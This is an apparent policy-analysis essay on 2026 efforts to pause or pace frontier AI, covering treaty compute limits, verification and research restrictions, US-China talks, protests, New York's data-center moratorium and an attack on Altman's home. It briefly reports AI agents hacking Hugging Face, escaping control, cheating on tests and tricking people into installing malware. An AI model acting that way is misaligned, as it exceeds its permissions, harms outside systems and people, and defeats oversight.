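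Countries that broke the agreement would first face sanctions. As a last resort, other members could sabotage or bomb their data centers. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters. Either superpower seems unlikely to accept these terms, and enforcement against one of them seems even less likely.

### How a fixed limit wears away

A limit on the number of operations would also become less effective over time, even if nobody cheated. Researchers keep finding better training methods and data, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

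*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale to measure progress. It estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. The draft treaty relies on an older estimate of three times. The table shows how many operations it would have taken, when the limit began, to match a later training run at that same limit.

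| Years after the limit begins | Limit of 10^26, sixfold gains | Limit of 10^24, sixfold gains | Limit of 10^24, threefold gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^25 |

Under a limit of 10^26 operations, a lab that complied could, after two years, train a model that would have taken 36 times as many operations when the limit took effect. The limit therefore would not guarantee a freeze at roughly today's level.

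A limit of 10^26 operations would not have been a freeze in 2026, since a lab could have kept advancing the frontier under it without changing its plans. On December 4, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, relayed a similar post by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, who said many of the models had used far less.

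In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on measuring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the largest ones could still have used more than 10^26. That correction is fair, but the limit would still let most of this year's Claude models through.

The draft's limit is 100 times lower, so it would stay effective for longer. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a legal run could match one that uses 10^26 operations today after a little over two and a half years. At threefold a year, that would take a little over four years. Efficiency gains would probably also slow during a halt, because researchers test many of their ideas on large training runs. Still, a limit on operations alone would work for only a few years, and PauseAI and the draft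 both call for the ability to pause for much longer.

The search for hidden chips would get harder too. Suppose inspectors start by ignoring clusters of up to 16 H100s and want to keep dangerous models just as far out of reach over time. With threefold gains, they would have to look for clusters of about five chips after one year and two chips after two years. With sixfold gains, a single H100 would be too powerful to ignore within two years.

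### What the draft does about this, and what it costs researchers

The technical body could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries agreed to it. The body would also test the mid-sized models that members train to see how much a given number of operations could now achieve.

But the draft's main answer is to restrict research that makes training more efficient. The restrictions would cover work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Officials would classify each restricted topic as "controlled" or "prohibited". Researchers could continue controlled work if they let officials monitor it. Members would have to stop people from doing, funding, publishing or even teaching prohibited work.

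Checking restrictions on research means monitoring people instead of machines. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics and track where they were employed. Some organizations would host foreign auditors. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main chip companies have about a million employees, though far fewer do the crucial research.

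Enforcing a pause would greatly restrict research freedom. A graduate student who found a way to train a language model with half the usual computing power might be unable to publish it, and would have to report it to a government office so that officials could contain it. American law similarly treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. Courts have not settled whether this violates the First Amendment, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have decided it. The same rule for AI would affect far more people, many of them working on ordinary commercial software.

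Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery would remain legal. The line would be hard to draw, since a better training method for a drug discovery program may also work for a chatbot. The draft expresses little enthusiasm for restricting research but says there is no way around it. A long halt probably would need something like this, but a pause of a year or two could do without it, which is a good reason for supporters to say how long a pause they have in mind.

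The draft lets companies keep running their existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not obviously seem able to help much with building superintelligence. It considered its plan sufficient "if implemented today," but warned that checks on running a model would have to be more invasive once AI could substantially automate AI research. By November 2026, METR had found that AI was probably responsible for most of a near-doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic. If a finished model can do restricted research overnight in a legal data center, interviews with 5,000 people will miss some of it.

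### Lighter checks between labs

The conditional pledge would not need all of this, at least among American labs, because they share a legal system and their staff change jobs and talk to each other.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which model and for how long. The company would then publish what share of its computing power goes to making models more capable. In their example, a lab that is racing uses 66% for this, while a lab that has slowed down uses 20% and has about half its chips serving customers.

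They admit that the basic version is too easy to cheat, because labs under pressure would label forbidden research as something else. With stricter auditing, they think the error could be about 6%. If that means percentage points, a lab that reported 20% might really be at 26%, which is still easy to distinguish from 66%. This would be enough to check a slowdown but perhaps not a complete stop, since a lab could do a lot of research with 6% of a huge supply of chips.

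Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would be roughly the kind of auditor that Stop the AI Race asked for in February, although Anthropic has not promised to stop.

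Access inside AI companies matters for checking a pause, because auditors who only watched for new products would miss unreleased models. The charts Kaplan published include three models, from August, September and November, that Anthropic had not released. 机器之心 reported that the November model was well ahead of the company's best public one.

Pachocki has suggested limiting pretraining loss instead of compute. Labs would adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. More efficient algorithms would not weaken this kind of limit, because loss measures how good the model is regardless of how much compute it took. But a lab could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable in the second stage of training, which pretraining loss doesn't cover. Kaplan, who welcomed the idea, thinks a complete system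 would have to make up for this and other drawbacks.

### Whether a pause would hand China the lead

If the United States paused alone, China would almost certainly catch up. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up. On Ho and colleagues' scale, six months of progress equals about half the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. That lead is noticeable but not commanding, and it has probably shrunk since. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, spoke in September of a "vanishing market lead."

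A small gap between American and Chinese labs means that a pause by the United States alone would soon stop protecting anyone, because a Chinese lab would reach the same dangerous level a few months later. It also means that the United States cannot count on staying ahead by racing, so it has more to gain from a joint pause than it would with a five-year lead.

The protesters want a joint pause, so the main worry is that China would sign and then cheat. The methods in the draft make it hard to cheat with a large data center, but not with several small ones or with a group of researchers working quietly on better algorithms. How much this matters depends on how much a secret project could achieve. As in the example with two labs, a cheater gains less when somebody notices quickly.

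American controls on chip exports make a deal both more and less likely. They give the United States something to offer, and fewer unmonitored chips in China would make checking easier. But they have convinced many people in China that talk of a slowdown is another attempt to hold their country back. In *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026), the consultant George Chen says that Xi is unhappy with the controls and that China "does not need U.S. permission" to speed up or slow down.

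The United States tightened the controls again just before the November summit. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the things that could test the truce with China. The controls probably slow Chinese labs down, because training a frontier model takes many advanced chips. But if the 2025 estimate of six months was right, the best Chinese lab had stayed close to the frontier despite them.

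The draft treaty would largely reverse this policy. Members could normally buy AI chips from each other, as long as the chips went to declared data centers, but outsiders could not. This gives China a real reason to join, but an American president would have to sell China the chips that the United States now withholds. Amodei wants both a "speed limit" for the two countries and a ban on selling advanced chips to China, and he may have to choose between them.

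### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

Neither Trump nor Xi seemed interested in a slowdown before they met in Washington on September 24. On September 14, the day Trump called AI risk a hoax, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would get in the way of sound global governance. Altman had tried flattery, telling Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

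Xi sounded more open at the summit. He said the two countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI is "always under human control," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The White House announced that the countries had set up a channel to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and would hold another exchange in November.

A communication channel with China would not limit AI development, but it could be useful. If an American lab's agents escaped and broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials in Beijing would need to find out quickly that it was an accident.

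CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two leaders also agreed to call AI "super intelligence," the term Trump prefers. This is awkward for the protesters because, if the word now covers all AI, a treaty that bans superintelligence sounds as if it would ban chatbots too.

### What came out of Shenzhen

The leaders met again on November 19, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The clearest result on AI concerned its military use. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024, the two countries had reached a narrower agreement about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons.

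The new promise seems worthwhile, but "involved" could mean anything from an officer weighing each decision to one clicking "approve" a hundred times an hour. The promise would be very hard to check, and it doesn't limit how capable AI becomes.

*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It quoted Trump as saying they had discussed superintelligence with great interest, but without going into what it means. The report is weak evidence because it comes from a little-known financial site and doesn't say what the guardrails would be. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

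Trump's vow to oppose "globalist" AI regulation left him and Xi far apart in public. Xi again said AI should stay under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

None of this pauses AI development or provides for inspections of data centers, but it resembles the early stages of the plan that Scher and colleagues sketch for reaching their treaty. Their first stage is a joint declaration by the two presidents that rules out certain uses of AI, and the second includes secure channels between officials. Limits on training come in the third stage, after the countries have shared information about their largest data centers and training runs. The two governments may have taken a step or so toward such a treaty, but there is no sign that either intends to reach one.

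Chinese officials say they want AI under human control and reject the alarm behind calls for a slowdown. Together, these positions suggest that China would discuss testing and safety standards long before it would accept a cap on training. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA thinks that Xi wants a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, but that any agreement is "a long way" off.

The United States has not offered China a joint pause, so Xi can call for cooperation without giving anything up. People who say China would never agree are guessing, and so are the protesters who hope it would. An American offer would show which of them is right, but Trump has shown no interest in making one.

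### Britain's "Manchester Compact"

Britain is trying to bring more countries into the discussion. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI could soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

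- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI works for the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The compact would not cap or pause AI development. A lab could follow all four guardrails and still train the most powerful model it was able to, provided it kept control of the model. But the independent checks could help verify a later pause, because inspectors who had spent years inside the labs would know what normal training looks like. Britain's AI Security Institute, which already tests frontier models, will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami and has offered to help other countries.

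Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. Much like the labs, Britain is waiting for others before it binds itself.

The plan also needs the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs both countries' support. China might sign a general statement about human control of AI, since Xi already speaks in favor of it. Trump rejected global rules less than two weeks before Burnham proposed some.

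## Whether protests change what labs and governments do

Stop the AI Race says protest has already influenced one lab leader. Before the first march, the local news site SFist (2026) quoted the group's event page on Hassabis's openness to a conditional pause: "That was the main ask of our Google DeepMind protest in September 2025." In a forum comment, Trazzi wrote that Hassabis had "finally agreed" to pause if everyone else did, which slightly overstates what Hassabis said at Davos.

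The hunger strike may have influenced him somewhat. But the group's main evidence is that he spoke after it, and several other things could explain why lab leaders began talking about slowing down.

### Protests and lab statements in order

| Date | Protests | Labs and their staff | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | hunger strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind | | |
| January 2026 | | Hassabis says he would advocate for a joint pause | |
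| February 24 | | Anthropic drops its own pause commitment | |
| March 21 | first march | | |
| April 7 | | | Anthropic reveals the hacking ability of Claude Mythos |
| June 4–8 | | Anthropic and OpenAI publish papers that mention slowing down | |
| July 11 | second march | | |
| July 21 | | | OpenAI reveals that its agents hacked Hugging Face |
| July 28–29 | | employees publish "Pacing the Frontier"; Altman speaks of a "need" to pace | |
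| September 3–8 | | Pachocki's essay; an Anthropic researcher resigns | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra and announces a Millennium Prize proof |
| September 12–13 | | Amodei and Altman call for slower development | |
| September 17 | third march | | |
| November 14 | treaty protest | | |

The September march could not have prompted Amodei and Altman's calls for a slowdown, because the group organized it in response to those calls.

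A lab or government acting after a protest is only weak evidence that the protest had an effect. Between March 21 and December 5, about 77% of days fell within 60 days after one of the group's San Francisco protests, so a lab statement published on a random day in that period would probably look like a response to one. If timing were enough, the group could also take credit for New York's halt on large data centers, which the governor ordered three days after the July march, but mostly because of utility bills.

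Hassabis might well have given the same answer without the strike. Trazzi himself argued during the fast that his request was reasonable given what Hassabis had already said about AI safety. Suppose Hassabis was 40% likely to give that answer if the strike had no effect on him, and 60% likely if it did. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the strike mattered should then raise that estimate only slightly, to 60%.

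The strike could also have worked indirectly, by making a journalist more likely to ask Hassabis that exact question. Nobody seems to have asked Hassabis or the journalist about this, though it would be easy to do.

Comparing the labs gives a slightly better test, because if protests had a strong effect, the labs that faced them should probably have moved further than the others. Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic, and five months later the company weakened its commitment to pause. The group marched on xAI in March, but Musk doesn't seem to have made any similar statement in response. Meta's chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier" although the group had not marched on Meta. These are too few companies to settle the question.

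### Security incidents, faster progress and employees

The labs' own explanations concern what their models were doing. In its account of the summer, Axios traced the calls for government intervention to a series of technical disclosures. In April, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software. In June, the company disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code. The Hugging Face breach followed, and Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally."

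Companies rarely credit protesters, even when protesters have influenced them, so the labs' silence about the marches is weak evidence that the marches had no effect. Altman's reaction to the breach is more informative, because soon afterwards he changed how he talked about speed and cited the breach as a reason.

The breach may explain less of the employees' statement than the timing suggests. "Pacing the Frontier" came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but a text acceptable to people at several rival companies usually takes longer than that to negotiate, so some of the work had probably started earlier. David Krueger, who spoke at the March protest, told Nolan that many signers probably had "a general sense of uneasiness that a lot of things contribute to." He went on to discuss misalignment and self-improving AI but did not mention the protests in the remarks Nolan quoted.

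Pressure from employees is partly a rival explanation to protest, but it is also how Trazzi expected protest to work. In September 2025 he defended targeting Anthropic by arguing that many of its employees cared about safety, so a man starving at the entrance would start arguments inside. He believed that such employees and Amazon, a major investor, had been the two main influences on Anthropic's position in 2024 on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

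Employees do seem to have influence, as OpenAI staff showed when they objected to Brockman's political donations. Axios reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, writing of it and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly." But lab employees could see for themselves what their models were doing, so to show that the marches mattered, the group would need to find employees who changed their minds or spoke up because of one. If its theory is right, it should be able to find a few, since it has been inviting lab staff to join since the spring.

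### What researchers have found about larger protests

The effects of protests are hard to measure because big crowds gather where many people already agree with them. If a politician then changes position, the protest may have caused the change, or an earlier shift in public opinion may have caused both.

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) gets around this problem in a study of the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on April 15, 2009. Rain keeps some people at home but has little to do with their politics, so the study compared places where it rained that day with places that were just as likely to get rain but stayed dry.

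The places with good weather had larger rallies and later had stronger local Tea Party groups. Republicans there also received about 7 to 14 more votes in the 2010 elections for each additional protester. Members of Congress from districts with large rallies began voting more conservatively. This is good evidence that protests can cause political change, but storms cover whole regions, so there are fewer independent comparisons than places.

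Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended those Tea Party rallies. At the same ratio of votes to attendees, a march of 200 would produce 1,400 to 2,800 votes, too few to matter in most congressional races. The ratio probably does not apply, because the Tea Party could back candidates in local elections across the country, whereas Stop the AI Race has mainly addressed a few unelected executives.

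The finding about local groups may carry over better. According to *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, almost everyone at the March protest knew somebody else who was going, and many had stayed away from earlier PauseAI protests. If some of them now organize their own protests, a small march could have a larger effect later. The November turnout does not suggest that this has happened on any scale in San Francisco.

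Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) compares peaceful and violent Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5%. Violence by protesters pushed news coverage and public concern towards crime and disorder. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, when riots followed the murder of Martin Luther King Jr., to estimate the effect of violent protests on voting. He found that they moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's election.

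Some civil rights protests were tiny. Four students began the 1960 lunch counter sit-in in Greensboro, North Carolina, but thousands of others soon copied them. Wasow found that peaceful protests drew the most attention when police or mobs attacked the protesters. Marchers who walk from OpenAI to Anthropic on a Saturday will probably not get the same coverage, because nobody is trying to stop them. Wasow's result about violence by protesters seems more relevant to the AI groups, because a single person can commit an attack that makes national news.

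In two online experiments with 2,772 participants, on animal rights and climate change, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) found that people supported a moderate group more when the same movement also had a radical one. The moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, had this effect, but radical demands did not. In earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme tactics reduced support for the people who used them.

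The size of a crowd matters less here because the participants only read about the groups. But the experiments made clear which group had done what, and news reports about AI protests often don't. A reader who thinks Stop the AI Race and Stop AI are one organization won't find the moderate group more reasonable by comparison. The experiments also measured what participants said right after reading, not whether they later voted or marched.

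No study with a comparable design seems to have measured the effects of the AI protests of 2025 and 2026. Four protests in one city are too few for the rainfall method. A researcher could try it on the October walkout, which took place in many cities on the same day, but an effect from gatherings as small as San Francisco's would be very hard to detect.

### Being ready for a crisis

PauseAI's leaders do not expect small protests to win a pause directly. Da Rui and Fournes think a major event will probably have to create a brief opportunity, and that only an existing movement can use it. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that politicians respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A few hundred marchers can show unity and commitment, but not large numbers.

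Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power fits this idea. A large anti-nuclear movement had existed there for decades when the Fukushima accident happened in Japan in March 2011. Within months, the government decided to close all the country's reactors by 2022. France, where the movement was weaker, kept its reactors after the accident.

The Hugging Face breach was probably the best opportunity the AI protesters have had. OpenAI disclosed it ten days after the July march, but the group's next two protests were both smaller than July's, and only the September one fell on a weekday. The breach alarmed many lab employees but did not visibly increase turnout in San Francisco. A larger organization might have used it more effectively, and a deadly incident would presumably have a much stronger effect.

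### New York's data center moratorium

Opponents of data centers have won far more than opponents of the AI race. In *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, Nolan (2026) reported that local resistance blocked or delayed 20 proposed projects worth $98 billion between April and June 2025. That was before the hunger strikes and the founding of Stop the AI Race. Some counties and towns have since imposed temporary bans, and voters rejected data centers in almost every ballot measure in November 2026.

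New York went furthest. In May 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul told reporters, "I'm not talking about a flat-out moratorium" (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). On June 4, the state legislature nevertheless passed a wide-ranging bill that included a one-year halt on data center permits. The bill would also have required developers to get at least a third of their energy from renewable sources (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*).

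Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill when she issued an executive order on July 14 imposing her own one-year pause, which made New York the first state with such a moratorium. The order stops the state from permitting new data centers of more than 50 megawatts, but exempts hospitals, research centers and educational institutions (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). Her office called the bill complex and said the order would take effect sooner. The bill was still awaiting her decision in early September (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). It is unclear whether she has acted on it since.

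Local opposition and an approaching election explain this reversal much better than the marches in San Francisco. Hochul cited electricity bills, water and noise, and said the scale of 30 pending applications had helped convince her. She was running for reelection and made the moratorium a centerpiece of her campaign. National politicians may also have helped, since Sanders had proposed a federal moratorium in March. No one involved seems to have mentioned a race to superintelligence.

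The order also required her to give up fairly little. ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), an Associated Press story, noted that the largest data centers had not been going to New York. Maine's governor vetoed a similar measure that would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill. Lawmakers in 15 states were considering bans in July, but none had taken effect by July 1.

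Kristen Gonzalez, the state senator who sponsored the data center bill, also co-sponsored a bill that would have made AI services warn users about possible errors. It passed almost unanimously. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other companies lobbied against it, and Hochul vetoed it on November 20, according to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. She said it was too broad and might violate free speech protections, which is a real objection. But she vetoed it 17 days after an election, and few people would have marched for it. The data center order had the support of angry residents and came less than four months before that election.

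Even a successful moratorium does little to bring about the pause that Stop the AI Race wants. A lab can build in another state. By the figures in the MIRI team's draft treaty, a data center just under New York's limit could also hold tens of thousands of H100 chips, enough to exceed the treaty's training limit in less than a day.

### The state lawmakers' letter, and governments that did not move

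A September 3 statement by five state legislators came much closer to the group's demand. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier labs to "immediately establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework," which the labs would negotiate together and third parties could verify. The signers came from New York, Illinois and California, and had led the work on what they called the country's three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety.

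Like the protesters, they wanted the labs to act together and accept outside checks. They asked for pacing rather than a pause, but were clearer than the protesters about how long it should last. They said the labs should keep working together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable systems. They also said the framework should not replace government action.

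There is little sign that protests led to this letter. The legislators said they were responding to reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. They were already working on AI safety laws, so protesters did not need to convince them. The letter has no legal force, and the labs do not appear to have set up the framework.

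Bores also gave a reason to doubt that they would. The week after the letter, he wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

The group's own appeals to governments had no visible result. San Francisco does not seem to have declared the AI emergency that the marchers wanted in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had ruled out a national pause that month, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The group and the French organization Pause IA planned a November march in Paris for an AI treaty, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, according to L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA*. Days later, Trump and Xi met without publicly taking up the treaty.

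The opposition to AI that has changed policy was mostly local, and it asked officials for things they could do on their own. A town board can refuse a permit, and its members may lose their seats if it doesn't, but no official can get every major lab in the world to pause together. The protesters could reply that this is a reason for more pressure at the national level, but their efforts there have so far been less effective than large turnouts at local zoning meetings.

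### The attacks on Sam Altman's home

The movement also had to deal with violence that its main groups neither organized nor wanted. On April 10, 2026, three weeks after the first march, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. About an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. He also had a manifesto warning that AI would cause human extinction, according to Nolan's April article. Two days later, police arrested two more people after somebody fired a gun near the house, but it was unclear at the time whether the shooting was related to Altman.

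Some commentators called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI activist. PauseAI denied this in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). He had joined its public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. Moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence, and that he had never held a role or attended an event. It banned him after the attack, and a moderator began deleting his messages before colleagues realized investigators might need them.

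He also had contact with Stop AI. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, quoted the group's account that he joined its online forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI said he stopped posting several months before the attack, after someone told him yes. Both groups condemned the violence, as did the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit and PauseAI's largest single funder.

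These contacts are weak evidence that either group caused the attack. Anyone can join a public forum, and a person already thinking about violence over AI would probably look for places where people discuss its dangers. He also received two warnings on the same forums, though they evidently didn't stop him.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticized these groups, told Goldman that when prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent, it is no surprise if a young and anxious follower turns to extreme action. Her argument does not depend on membership. It is plausible, and it should make activists careful about how certain they sound. It also applies to the labs. After the attack, Altman called on people to "de-escalate the rhetoric," but Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* pointed out that in 2015 he had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the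 greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." If the warning is true, people need to hear it, even though somebody may react badly.

PauseAI argued that peaceful groups make violence less likely, because the alternative is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone." Valerie Sizemore, a Stop AI leader, said that organizing gives people "something other than violence to do." Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned that ignoring such concerns can feed resentment. These claims and Weiss-Blatt's could all be right, since the same message can calm one person and alarm another. Two or three cases are too few to tell which effect is larger.

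Stop the AI Race does not seem to have published a response to the attack, and neither Goldman nor Nolan reported any link between the group and Moreno-Gama. The group had promised that its March protest would be peaceful, and its next march, in July, started at OpenAI. But it has less control over who represents it than PauseAI, which vets its volunteers. Stop AI took part in the March protest, and many other groups have been invited to join the marches. If someone from one of these groups attacked a lab, many reports would probably name Stop the AI Race.

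The attack drew attention away from peaceful protest almost immediately, much as Wasow's research would suggest. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US flew to Washington that week to prepare a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meet members of Congress, but when she landed, reporters wanted to know about the firebombing.
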